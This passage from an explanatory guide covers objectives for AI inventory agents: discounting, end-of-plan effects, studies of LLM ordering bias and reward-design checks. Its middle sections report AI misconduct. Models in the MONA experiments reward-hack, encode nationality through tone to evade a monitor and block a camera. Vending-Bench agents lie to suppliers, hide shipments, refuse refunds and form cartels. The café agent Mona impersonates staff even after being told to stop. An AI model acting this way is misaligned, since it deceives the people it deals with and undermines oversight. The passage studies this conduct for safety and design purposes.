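How far ahead a discounting agent looks also depends on how large the later cost is. If each unit short cost $99, the agent with the daily factor of 0.87 would build in week 2 after all, because even a seventh of $99 is more than the holding cost. In week 2, an agent with a hard two-week horizon would ignore the week-4 shortage however much it cost.

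The cost of capital gives little reason to discount future costs heavily when planning orders. A rate of 10% a year corresponds to a weekly discount factor of about 0.998. If the objective includes purchase costs, discounting already accounts for the interest lost by buying early, so a holding cost that includes interest counts it twice. Engineers may prefer a lower factor because it makes training easier, but they should then judge the finished policy on undiscounted costs over a long run. In Booth and colleagues' experiment, the ranking of reward functions changed almost completely with the discount factor, which is a good reason not to treat the factor as a technical detail.

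### What happens at the end of the plan

If a plan has a fixed end and the model assigns no value to what remains after the last period, the agent will run down the stock and leave customers waiting.

Suppose the shop plans 13 weeks at a time, demand is 100 units every week, and each unit costs $20 to buy. Serving a customer in week 12 costs $20, while leaving that customer waiting costs $9 a week for the two weeks left in the plan, or $18. The agent therefore stops ordering after week 11. This saves $4,000 in purchases and adds $2,700 in shortage penalties, so the plan looks $1,300 cheaper, but the shop begins week 14 with an empty shelf and 200 people waiting. The agent would also have used up any safety stock.

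The purchase price matters here, unlike in the original example, because the agent can avoid buying the goods by waiting for the plan to finish.

One remedy is a terminal value, a credit for whatever stock remains at the end. If the model credits $20 for each leftover unit and charges $20 for each unit still owed, the net purchase cost is the same for every plan and the last week is like any other. The credit has to be about right, because at $22 each extra unit bought in the last week would earn $22 but cost only $21, $20 to buy and $1 to hold, so the agent would fill the stockroom.

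A good terminal value can replace a longer horizon. In the capacity example, each of the first 20 units left at the end of week 2 saves $9 in week 4 and costs $1 to hold in week 3, so it is worth $8. At the end of week 3, the first 20 units are worth $18 each, because each would otherwise be missing for two weeks, and the next 20 are worth $9 each. An agent that counts only the current week's costs but receives these credits will order 120 units in weeks 2 and 3, and the shop will pay $60. However, someone or something that looks further ahead has to supply the credits.

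Another remedy is a rolling horizon, in which the agent makes a long plan, carries out only the first week, and then plans again. The end of the plan stays far enough away to have little effect on the order the agent places. *Generative Probabilistic Planning for Optimizing Supply Chain Networks* (Ahn, Olivar and colleagues, 2024) simulated this for a consumer goods company with a 13-week horizon. But longer horizons depend on less accurate forecasts. In that company's data, the typical forecast error ranged from 30% to 50% of demand, and was higher for later weeks.

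Replanning does not help if the horizon is too short. With a two-week horizon, a $20 purchase price and no terminal value, the shop would never order, because every week the agent would calculate that serving a customer costs $20 and leaving that customer waiting until the end of the plan costs only $18.

A minimum closing stock is the easiest remedy to explain. The shop could require every plan to end with nobody waiting and at least 38 units on the shelf, its usual safety stock. This needs no estimate of what a leftover unit is worth, but a fixed minimum does not adapt to circumstances. If the shop in the capacity example kept 40 units at the end of every ordinary week, it would be ready for the peak, but it would pay $40 a week all year when it could prepare for the peak for $60.

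An agent is sometimes right to run down its stock. In the test problems that Liu and colleagues used, leftover stock has no value after the last scored week, so a good agent should finish with as little as possible. A company that plans to train its agent on similar problems and use it in a shop that stays open should first change the final score to give leftover stock a value.

### Forgetting goods already on order

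Language-model agents can be short-sighted even when nobody gives them a short horizon. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested them in the beer game, a simulation researchers have long used to study how people order stock. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a manufacturer each order from the next stage up. Goods take two periods to arrive, or three for the manufacturer. Holding a unit costs $0.50 a period and each unit owed costs $1.

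Customer demand was a random whole number from 0 to 8 each period. The researchers used two simpler models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1, and two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5. Some chains had the same model at every stage, and others had one reasoning model among three simpler ones. Each configuration ran 32 times, with 20 periods per run.

Orders fluctuated more the closer they were to the manufacturer, although the pattern of customer demand never changed. This is known as the bullwhip effect. To look for a cause, Jiang and colleagues estimated how strongly each agent's orders responded to stock on the shelf and to goods already on order. A rational agent would treat the two much the same, ordering one fewer unit for each unit on the shelf or on its way. In every configuration, the agents gave too little weight to goods on order.

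For example, suppose a shop with a three-week delivery delay is 100 units below its usual stock. The agent orders 100 extra units in week 1. The shelf still looks low in weeks 2 and 3, so it orders another 100 each week. All 300 units arrive over the next three weeks, leaving the shop with 200 too many. The agent then cuts its orders, so the supplier sees a surge in orders followed by a slump.

Jiang and colleagues tested a conventional policy that sets a stock target from recent demand and subtracts incoming goods. They found no significant bullwhip effect or neglect of goods on order, whereas two reinforcement-learning methods showed both problems. A designer who uses a language model can therefore have code calculate stock on the shelf plus goods on order minus units owed, and give the model that single figure.

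### Better agents, worse chain

Jiang and colleagues also replaced one simpler agent at a time with a reasoning model. When the agents could not see stock levels at other stages, upgrading the wholesaler, distributor or manufacturer lowered that stage's own cost but raised the total for the chain. The upgraded agent was better at its assigned task of minimising its own cost with local information.

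The results were different when every stage had a reasoning model, or when all the agents could see stock and unfilled orders throughout the chain:

| Models at all four stages | Total cost, local information | Total cost, shared information |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | $751 | $585 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | $487 | $407 |
| GPT-4.1 | $642 | $586 |
| GPT-5 | $567 | $412 |

Sharing information lowered the total by between 9% and 27%, and one stage no longer gained at the chain's expense. But agents with shared information were also instructed to make "globally optimal decisions", while the others had to decide solely on their own state, so some of the improvement may have come from the broader goal. Even with shared information, the agents still underweighted goods on order, though this bias did less harm.

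The experiment is still a useful warning for a company that buys a better ordering agent for one warehouse, because a fall in that warehouse's costs is weak evidence about the whole supply chain. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

### One objective for several sites

The capacity example can also show what a narrow objective costs. Suppose a warehouse supplies the shop, and the limit of 120 units a week applies to deliveries from the factory to the warehouse. Each week, the warehouse fills as much of the shop's order as it can. Building up 40 units for the peak would cost the warehouse $60 and save the shop $540 in shortage costs.

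The chain pays $60 only if the warehouse agent's score includes the shop's shortages and the agent plans three weeks ahead. If the score leaves out the shortages or the horizon stays at one week, the chain pays $540.

The company can widen the objective by giving both sites one combined score. Alternatively, it can keep separate scores and charge the warehouse $9 a week for each missing unit it failed to supply. The charge lets each manager run a separate site, but someone has to decide which shortages are the warehouse's fault. If the shop forgot to order, charging the warehouse would only teach its agent to hold too much stock.

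Ahn and colleagues, who work at the software company Noodle AI, used a reward that adds up a score for every site. A site's score falls when its predicted stock is above or below a reference level. The agent chooses shipments for the whole network. They trained it on 18 months of records from the consumer goods company and tested it in simulation on six months of later data, covering 500 high-volume products.

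By the 13th week of the simulation, lost sales were 75% lower than under the company's actual shipments, and excess stock was 20% lower. In a version where a lost sale counted five times as much as an excess unit, lost sales fell by 81% and excess stock by only 4%. The agent also used a different forecasting and planning method from the company's, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of the combined score. A sum over sites can hide one badly served site, just as an average fill rate can hide a neglected product.

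### Short horizons as a safeguard

In all these examples, looking further ahead helps the agent, but a longer horizon also gives it more ways to exploit a faulty objective. Suppose a language-model agent can change the delivery times shown on the shop's website, and its score counts only holding costs and shortages. It could quote long delivery times in week 2 so that fewer customers order in week 4. Its score would improve because it had driven customers away, and no single week's records would make this obvious.

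Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed limiting the horizon for this reason. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call their method Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a task strengthens all the earlier actions that led to it. Under MONA, training strengthens each action only according to

immediate reward + approval.

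The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing the outcome. It works like the terminal values in the capacity example. A planner who knows about the peak could credit the agent with $8 for each of the first 20 units left at the end of week 2, and the agent would build up stock without receiving a reward for what happens in week 4. But it would gain nothing from quoting long delivery times in week 2 unless the planner approved of that. Farquhar and colleagues prove, in a causal model, that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to win the overseer's approval, including by deception.

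### Experiments with MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three artificial settings. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very simple tests, which its code could pass easily. The model trained this way got a higher reward than the MONA-trained model but did worse on separate, high-quality tests. The setting was somewhat contrived, since the researchers had to tell the model to be a bad programmer so that training could improve it.

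In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through tone, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never detected this. The MONA-trained model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality, and changing the applicant's nationality did not affect its decisions.

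The third setting was a small grid in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects the box, but an agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole for extra reward. Agents with longer horizons learned to do this, but the fully myopic agent did not. The overseer's estimates did not have to be perfect, and even when they were very noisy, a somewhat longer horizon could produce good behaviour without blocking the camera.

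The source of the approval mattered more. In another version of the loan experiment, a second, fixed model completed the task after each rewrite, and its result served as the approval. The agent soon learned to pass nationality to that model through the tone of the summary. Using real or simulated outcomes as approval therefore brings back the incentive that MONA is meant to remove.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) followed up on the grid experiment. In the data released from the original experiment, an agent with ordinary training exploited the camera 91.5% of the time, while one with MONA and perfect approval never did and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect approval with estimates from simple trained classifiers. The best agent trained this way never exploited the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

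This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that usually fails has little opportunity to cheat. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most results come from a single run. Longer training might produce a useful agent or bring the cheating back.

### What a short horizon costs

Under MONA, an agent cannot learn a good long-term strategy unless the overseer recognises its value. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. MONA would probably have prevented AlphaGo from learning that move. Similarly, if the shop's planner overlooks the peak in week 4, a one-week agent will too, and the shop will pay $540.

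David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, told the podcast AXRP (2025) that collecting approval would be expensive, and that this might outweigh any savings from simpler training. He was optimistic about performance because people can often recognise a good plan that they could not have thought of themselves. He also said the team had hoped for more realistic demonstrations than it managed to produce.

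MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step, so the designer has to decide how long a step should be. Lindner advises choosing the longest step in which the model could not cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan that people could not undo. For example, an overseer might stop an agent after an hour and judge whether its approach is good, instead of letting it work for a day and scoring the result. Developers can also let the agent optimise several steps and add the approval at the end. In the grid, longer horizons tended to improve performance but also made cheating more likely.

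Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They expected it to become useful once agents could hide reward hacking from monitors, or earlier where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

The case for a short horizon is weak when an agent can only choose order quantities, because it has few ways to cheat over several weeks and the capacity example shows how much foresight can save. An agent that can also email suppliers, change prices or edit stock records has many more ways to cheat. A company can let a conventional optimiser plan quantities over a long horizon and have a person approve the language model's other actions before their results are known.

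## Giving the trade-off to a language-model agent in words

A company often gives a language-model agent its objective as a sentence instead of a formula. The owner of the weekly shop might write, "Keep the product in stock, but don't hold too much." An optimiser can't run on that, because it needs one number for the holding cost and another for the shortage penalty. A language model will place an order anyway, and the order implies a shortage penalty that the owner didn't choose. If the model brings stock up to 115 units, it is acting as if each customer's wait costs about $2.20, and if it brings stock up to 150, about $20.

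If the instruction doesn't state the trade-off, the model's training determines it, so the trade-off can change when the company switches models, even if the instruction stays the same. Writing the two costs into the instruction removes the ambiguity. But a language model may repeat the costs correctly and still order a quantity that doesn't follow from them.

### Orders that hardly respond to costs

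In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) tested whether GPT-4, GPT-4o and the small model LLaMA-8B act on the costs they are given. Each unit sold for 12 francs, unsold units were worthless, and demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. A unit cost 3 francs in one condition and 9 in the other. The prompt included all of this and an instruction to maximise total profit. Each model placed orders for 15 rounds, with feedback after each, and the researchers repeated every condition ten times.

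| | Average order at a cost of 3 francs | Average order at a cost of 9 francs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best order | 225 | 75 | −150 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 | −7 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 | −7 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 | +11 |
| People in an earlier experiment | 177 | 134 | −43 |

Tripling the cost should have reduced the order by 150 units, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o reduced it by only 7. All three models ordered fairly close to the average demand of about 150 units, and their explanations often mentioned "balance". In one round GPT-4o ordered 230 units when the best order was 75, and described this as balancing profit against risk.

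The researchers then put the formula for the best order in the prompt and changed the range of demand to 901–1,200 units. GPT-4o's average orders were now within about one unit of the best ones. GPT-4 ordered 1,112 units instead of 1,125, partly because it sometimes calculated the right quantity and then adjusted it. LLaMA-8B ordered 1,002 in the same condition. This 11% shortfall is large given that demand could vary by only 300 units, and it put the order below average demand when it should have been 75 units above it.

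Liu and colleagues conclude that these biases come from the models' architecture, not from missing knowledge. But supplying the formula removed nearly all of GPT-4o's error, which suggests that missing knowledge was the main cause in at least that model.

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, measured the same drift in five models with an anchoring factor, α:

order = average demand + (1 − α) × (best order − average demand).

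A model with α = 0 places the best order, and one with α = 1 orders average demand whatever the costs. In a task where the product was cheap to buy, GPT-4.1 had an α of 0.405, and GPT-4o had values of 1 and 0.925 under two wordings of the goal. DeepSeek-V3 had an α of 1.375, which means it moved from average demand away from the best order. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no anchoring, so not every language model has this bias.

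In the weekly shop, a factor of 0.405 would lower the stock target from 138 to 123. The shop would pay 17% more than necessary, and the agent would act as if the shortage penalty were $3.50 instead of the $9 in its instructions.

Prompting the models to reason more deliberately reduced the drift. Qwen 2.5's factor fell from 0.70 to about 0.26. Changing the goal from earning profit to avoiding losses did not reliably change the models' attitude to risk.

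In a longer task with uncertain delivery times, the models also settled on very different combinations of stock and shortage under the same costs:

| Model | Average stock, in periods of demand | Periods with a stockout | Average cost per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.7 | 54% | 794 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.4 | 25% | 332 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 6.8 | 26% | 649 |

Qwen 2.5 held nearly three times as much stock as GPT-4.1 but ran out about as often. The extra stock reflected an inefficient plan rather than a stronger preference for avoiding shortages, so telling Qwen to give shortages less weight would have been the wrong fix.

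Liu and colleagues found that models chase demand, moving their orders towards the last period's demand, far more often than people do, but Zhao and colleagues found that models chase it less than people do. The measure in *Large Language Newsvendor* probably exaggerates chasing. Even if orders only vary at random, an unusually low order tends to be followed by a shortage and then a higher order, which looks like chasing.

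Newer models have replaced all seven models in these two studies, so the error sizes are weak evidence about current agents. More recent tests use harder problems, in which the model also has to work out what is going wrong.

### Seeing the problem and paying too much to solve it

Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, put a language model in charge of ordering for an electronics importer for 26 weeks. The prompt stated the costs: $1 a week to hold a unit, $20 for each missed sale, $4 to ship a unit by sea and $15 to ship it by air. The model could not directly observe six changing conditions, including demand, port congestion and the supplier's health. It received only symptoms of them, such as longer waits at the port, and had to write down its reasoning with every order.

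The researchers compared each run with two programs. The first was a textbook rule that always ordered up to about 93 units and ignored every symptom. The second calculated the probability of each hidden condition from the same symptoms the model saw, simulated about 200 possible futures, and chose the cheapest of a small set of actions. The score was

skill = (cost of the simple rule − cost of the agent) / (cost of the simple rule − cost of the second program).

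In one run the simple rule cost $9,101, the second program $6,932 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Claude's skill was therefore 0.26, meaning it achieved about a quarter of the possible saving. Each model ran once on each of 50 simulated histories.

| Model | Hidden problems noticed | Average skill | Runs cheaper than the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
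| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

All four models noticed most problems, usually within a week. But two of them did worse on average than a rule that noticed nothing.

DeepSeek's response to a two-week canal closure shows how this can happen. The model diagnosed the closure correctly, then fixed its freight rate for four weeks, flew in some units and ordered another 80, although weekly demand was about 20 and 117 units were already on their way. The closure soon ended, but the shop still had to pay for the extra stock.

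Claude made the opposite mistake in the run described above. It recognised that the port was congested, yet counted 104 units in transit as usable stock and stopped ordering by sea. It then had nothing to sell for four weeks, which cost $660 to $823 a week. Elsewhere it overspent, and in each of the nine scored runs where it lost to the simple rule, it spent more on air freight alone than the amount it lost by.

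A model can correctly diagnose port congestion and still choose the wrong response, because the choice also depends on how likely an extra unit is to prevent a missed sale. Flying in a unit costs $15 and a missed sale costs $20, so air freight pays only if that chance is about 75% or higher, ignoring any later use for the unit. Congestion alone isn't enough to determine whether the chance is 30% or 90%.

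The second program had an advantage because it had the exact probabilities built into the simulator. The simple rule lacked this information about the hidden conditions, so its wins are more informative. At least two of the four models have since been superseded, and progress has been fast. On another business simulation, Vending-Bench 2, the result for xAI's Grok rose from $3,887 with version 4.5 to $10,537 with version 4.7.

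### A year of business scored on the bank balance

Andon Labs, a company that gives AI agents businesses to run, tests models in *Vending-Bench 2*. Each model gets $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco to run for one year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, orders stock and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, some go out of business, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. Andon Labs tells the model that it will be "judged solely on" its bank balance at the end of the year and that it should do "whatever it takes" to maximise it.

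The latest detailed comparison, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026), also covers conduct in the Arena, a version in which several agents run competing vending machines at the same location.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it was never charged for |
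| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; hid duplicate shipments; refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers; refused refunds; never colluded |

Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the invented price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous distributor's prices. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its own notes.

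The score also leaves out the cost of running the model. A simulated year costs $810 in computing fees with Astra and $104 with Sol. Subtracting those fees would shrink Astra's lead from $1,087 to $381.

### What the prompt, training and suspicion explain

The prompt explains part of this conduct. A refund lowers the bank balance, and Andon Labs does not list reputation among the influences on sales, so a model has no obvious financial reason to give refunds. Honesty has a weight of zero in the score. A phrase like "whatever it takes" also encourages the model to treat every other consideration as expendable.

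But the models behave very differently under the same instructions, so their training must matter too. Opus 5 joined cartels in every Arena game, while its successor considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it. OpenAI's models changed in the other direction, since Sol was the first GPT model Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers.

The difference was large between two older models in the Arena. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made more money than Claude Opus 4.7, quoted real prices to suppliers and refunded every customer, though it took part in price cartels. Opus 4.7 invented quotes and paid none of the hundreds of refunds customers requested.

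The results show that a model can earn a high balance without lying, since Astra earned the highest balance in the September comparison. They don't show that honesty increases earnings. When the models played alone, Opus 4.7 finished with $10,937 and GPT-5.5 with $7,524. The two also differ in many ways besides honesty.

Models may also treat the exercise as a game. Bluffing in the board game Diplomacy doesn't make someone a dishonest person, because all the players have agreed to it. The objection to this defence is that the prompt describes a business and contains no such agreement. Many people would not invent a supplier's quote even in a simulation scored only on money.

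Andon Labs found that Claude Fable 5.2 knew it was in Vending-Bench and remembered details from the research paper, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The model took a supplier's closure for a set-up and suspected that the businesses it dealt with were fake. It placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices, bargained weakly and finished 12th. Its suspicion may have made it too cautious, although the report does not establish that this caused the low score.

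Andon Labs could distinguish between these explanations by running the same models once with an explicit rule against false statements and once with a clear statement that everyone is playing a game. Meanwhile, a company that wants its agent to tell suppliers the truth should say so in the instructions, because with only a profit target, the agent's honesty depends on the model's training.

### A café that ordered too much and then too little

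In the spring of 2026, Andon Labs put an agent called Mona in charge of a real café in Stockholm. Human baristas made the coffee, while Mona hired staff, dealt with suppliers and ordered stock. Landymore (2026) reported in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona's brief instructions were to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the operational details itself.

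At first Mona used Google's Gemini and bought far too much. It ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, it bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches, according to a post by Andon Labs that Willison (2026) quotes. AP's *The barista is human* (2026) reported that by May the café had made more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of its budget left.

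Mona also ordered too little, so a higher penalty for leftover stock would not have fixed its ordering. It bought too much bread on some days, and on others ordered so late that the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times in two weeks and had to pay for emergency deliveries. It also placed ten separate orders with one supplier of disposables within 48 hours.

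Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the model's limited memory: once an old order dropped out of the text the model could read, the model had no record of it. The beer-game agents described earlier also gave too little weight to goods on order. A reliable list of stock and open orders would help more here than a better statement of the trade-off.

Andon Labs later moved Mona to GPT-5.5. When a reporter visited in June for Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), Mona was checking stock down to the last box, but it hadn't ordered any cinnamon buns and most of the menu was unavailable. This suggests that the new model tended to order too little, although its general goal was still profit.

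One visit is weak evidence of a lasting habit. The café was also down to 18,486 kronor of its original 300,000, which is a good reason to order less. By November it was still losing money. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days running the model cost at least as much as the day's revenue.

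### A contest won by selling nothing

A clear numerical goal can also reward the wrong behaviour if its horizon is too short. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench, let models invent real businesses and compete to make the most profit. According to Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each launched five businesses on 30 November 2026, with $1,000 per business and no human help. They could not contact strangers to make sales, and had to offer easy refunds and deliver within 24 hours. Andon Labs published the results after 77 hours of trading.

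| Model | Total sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money, so an agent that had spent nothing would have beaten all three agents. Astra came first because it spent the least, including only $65 per business on advertising.

The score counted what each business spent on setting up a website and finding customers, but not what those efforts might earn after the third day. One of Claude's businesses, Santa Picked Up, had made four sales and lost $177 by about 3 December, when most of its season was presumably still to come. The same fault makes a planning agent run down its stock at the end of a 13-week plan.

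Only a longer trial could show whether Claude's businesses would have succeeded. Claude made 11 sales, but its funeral-programme business made two sales and still lost $503, the largest loss of all. Profit over 77 hours mainly measures how little an agent spends, so a company that wants its agent to build something should judge it over a longer period or put a value on what it has built so far.

### A weak instruction and a better one

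A manager in a hurry might give the shop's agent this instruction:

> Keep customers happy, avoid excess stock and maximise profit.

An agent that took the instruction to maximise profit literally would hold no stock. The shop's customers wait and buy anyway, so a shortage loses no sales, while every unit on the shelf costs money. The words "happy" and "excess" have no numbers attached, so the agent has to guess how much weight to give them against profit.

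A better instruction gives the rate of exchange and says where it stops applying:

> Every Monday, decide how much to order. Each unit left at the end of a week costs $1, and each unit that a customer is still waiting for costs $9. It is worth holding up to nine extra units for a week to spare one customer a week's wait. Choose the plan with the lowest expected cost over the next 13 weeks. The shop will stay open after that, so plan to finish with nobody waiting and at least 38 units on the shelf. Never store more than 150 units. Never lie to a supplier or customer, refuse a refund the shop owes, or alter the stock records, however much money that would save. Ask me before ordering more than 180 units, or if the stock records look wrong, or if the cheapest plan would need more than 150 units of space. If I haven't replied by noon, bring stock up to 138 units, but do not order more than 180.

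The first paragraph states the trade-off twice, once as numerical weights and once as a comparison that the owner can judge. If nine extra units seems absurd to the owner, the weights are wrong. The instruction avoids the word "balance" because it doesn't specify how much of one goal the model should give up for another.

The second paragraph sets the horizon and a minimum closing stock, so the agent can prepare for a known peak without emptying the shelves at the end of the plan.

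The agent should have only a few rules that it may never trade away. A ban on lying to suppliers should be one of them, because the owner doesn't want the agent to consider what it would gain by lying. The agent should weigh the risk of running out of stock against other goals, because an agent that gives strict priority to preventing shortages fills the stockroom.

The threshold for asking should be high enough that the owner keeps reading the questions. In ordinary weeks the agent orders whatever the shop sold in the previous week, so an order above 180 units should come up less than once in 200 weeks. The agent also needs a default for when the owner doesn't answer, because waiting has the same effect as deciding to order nothing.

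The same instruction could cover the agent's running costs. The owner of a shop with ten sales a day might limit the agent to $5 of computing a week and let a simple rule handle routine orders.

Better wording helped in both of the 2025 studies. But two of the four models in *STOCKTAKE* did worse than a textbook rule, even though the prompt gave exact costs. Better instructions can specify what an agent should calculate, but the agent may still calculate it incorrectly.

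### Leaving the arithmetic to a solver

The alternative is to give the costs to a conventional program and let the language model supply what the program can't read for itself. Suppose an email tells the agent that a festival will raise next week's demand from 100 units to 160. The work could divide like this:

1. The language model reads the email and changes the demand forecast to 160.
2. The ordering program applies the $9 penalty and $1 holding cost and returns a stock target of 198.
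3. A line of code compares the target with the 150-unit stockroom and blocks the order.
4. The program calculates that staying within the limit would add about $114 to that week's expected cost.
5. The language model asks the owner whether extra space is available for less than that.

Without the program, a model with GPT-4.1's anchoring factor would have chosen about 183 units, even with the correct forecast. It might also have requested more space from the owner without being able to state its value.

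The evidence on how much freedom to leave the model is mixed. *STOCKTAKE* supports leaving it less freedom, because the models diagnosed problems well but misjudged the costs of their responses. A company could feed a language model's diagnoses into a program like Deb and Krishnan's second one, though *STOCKTAKE* did not test that combination.

In the Gemini 3 Flash test described at the start, however, the model did better when it could override an algorithm's recommendation than when it only supplied the algorithm with demand estimates. A solver can use only the information in its inputs, which helps explain why GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 usually beat the textbook rule in *STOCKTAKE*.

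A reasonable compromise is to let the model change the recommended order within a fixed range and require it to name the fact the solver missed. For the shop, the range might be 20 units either way. This allows useful corrections but prevents overreactions like DeepSeek's to the canal closure. The right range depends on the model and on how much relevant information arrives as text.

JD.com already combines the two kinds of software in planning. *Leveraging LLM-Based Agents for Intelligent Supply Chain Planning* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one agent identifies what a planner is asking for and another breaks the request into steps. Other agents retrieve the data and either write short analysis programs or call forecasting functions that the company already trusts. The system revises its list of steps as results come in.

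JD.com reports that weekly data processing and analysis took about 40% less time, that the share of plans within 5% of the actual result rose by 22%, and that stock fulfilment rose by about 2% to 3%. These figures cover the whole system, so they do not show how much of the gain came from the existing functions, or whether the language model would have done worse without them.

Pairing a model with a solver protects only the decisions that pass through the solver. Code can reject an order for 200 units, but it can't easily recognise an invented quote in an email to a supplier. Written prohibitions may not prevent deceptive emails either. Mona emailed Stockholm's alcohol licensing department under an Andon Labs employee's name, reasoning that officials would reply faster to a person. After staff told it to stop, it did the same under another employee's name. A person should therefore approve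 messages like these before the agent sends them.

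## Testing the objective before and during use

A reviewer can find many faults in an objective with simple arithmetic before anyone trains or runs an agent. The reviewer writes down two plans, works out what each would lead to, and calculates how the objective would score the results. Simulations find other faults but take more work, so they come later.

### Plans whose ranking nobody disputes

The reviewer starts with pairs of plans that everyone involved would rank the same way. If the formula gives the worse plan a better score, a capable agent will pursue the worse plan.

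For the weekly shop, one such pair is a stock target of 138 units and a shelf left empty all year. The formula that gave equal weights to the fill rate and the holding cost in dollars fails this test, because it scores the empty shelf at 0 and the target of 138 at about −19.

Another pair of plans tests the horizon. One plan orders every week for 13 weeks, and the other stops after week 11 and leaves 200 customers waiting. An objective with no terminal value rates the second plan $1,300 cheaper, though nobody would choose it for a shop that stays open. A reviewer should write at least one pair for each goal and one for the end of the plan.

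Knox and colleagues proposed this check and seven others, and tried them on the reward functions in 19 papers about self-driving cars. For nine of the functions, they could estimate the scores for a car that crashes halfway to its destination and a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score.

A reward for partial progress can score a crash above staying parked. Suppose a car gains 1 point for every 100 metres it travels and loses 10 for a crash. On a 10-kilometre trip, a car that crashes halfway scores 50 − 10 = 40 points, while a parked car scores 0.

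All eight teams that described their process tuned the reward by trial and error. A team working this way will probably notice if the car crashes constantly, and adjust the reward until the crashes stop. But the adjusted reward may still give a crash a higher score than a safe drive in situations the team never tried. The team can check for this in a few minutes by directly scoring a drive that crashes and one that doesn't.

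### Indifference points

Some faulty objectives rank every obvious pair of outcomes correctly. If the shop's formula counts complaints as well as shortages, so that each unit short costs $18 instead of $9, it still ranks a stocked shop above an empty one. To catch this error, the reviewer has to check how much of one goal the formula trades for another.

An indifference point is where the objective scores two outcomes equally. At p = $9, being 100 units short for one week costs $900. Carrying one extra unit all year costs $52, so the shortage scores the same as carrying about 17 extra units all year. The reviewer should ask the planner whether those two outcomes are equally bad. With the double counting, the figure would be about 35 units, which the planner might well reject. If the planner would carry 50 extra units all year to avoid such a week, the penalty should be $26.

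Asking about both small and large amounts helps. A planner might accept nine extra units for a week to spare one customer's wait. To avoid 100 waits in the same week, the planner might insist on carrying far more extra units all year than the 17 that this rate implies. No single penalty per wait fits both answers, because the formula treats 100 waits in one week the same as 100 waits spread over the year. The shop then needs a limit on the weekly shortage, or a penalty that rises with its size.

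Indifference points can also reveal how much risk an objective accepts. Knox and colleagues compare a safe outcome with a gamble between a better one and a worse one. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* has an example in which a successful drive scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −50. If q is the chance of success, driving and staying parked are equally good when

10q − 50(1 − q) = 0,

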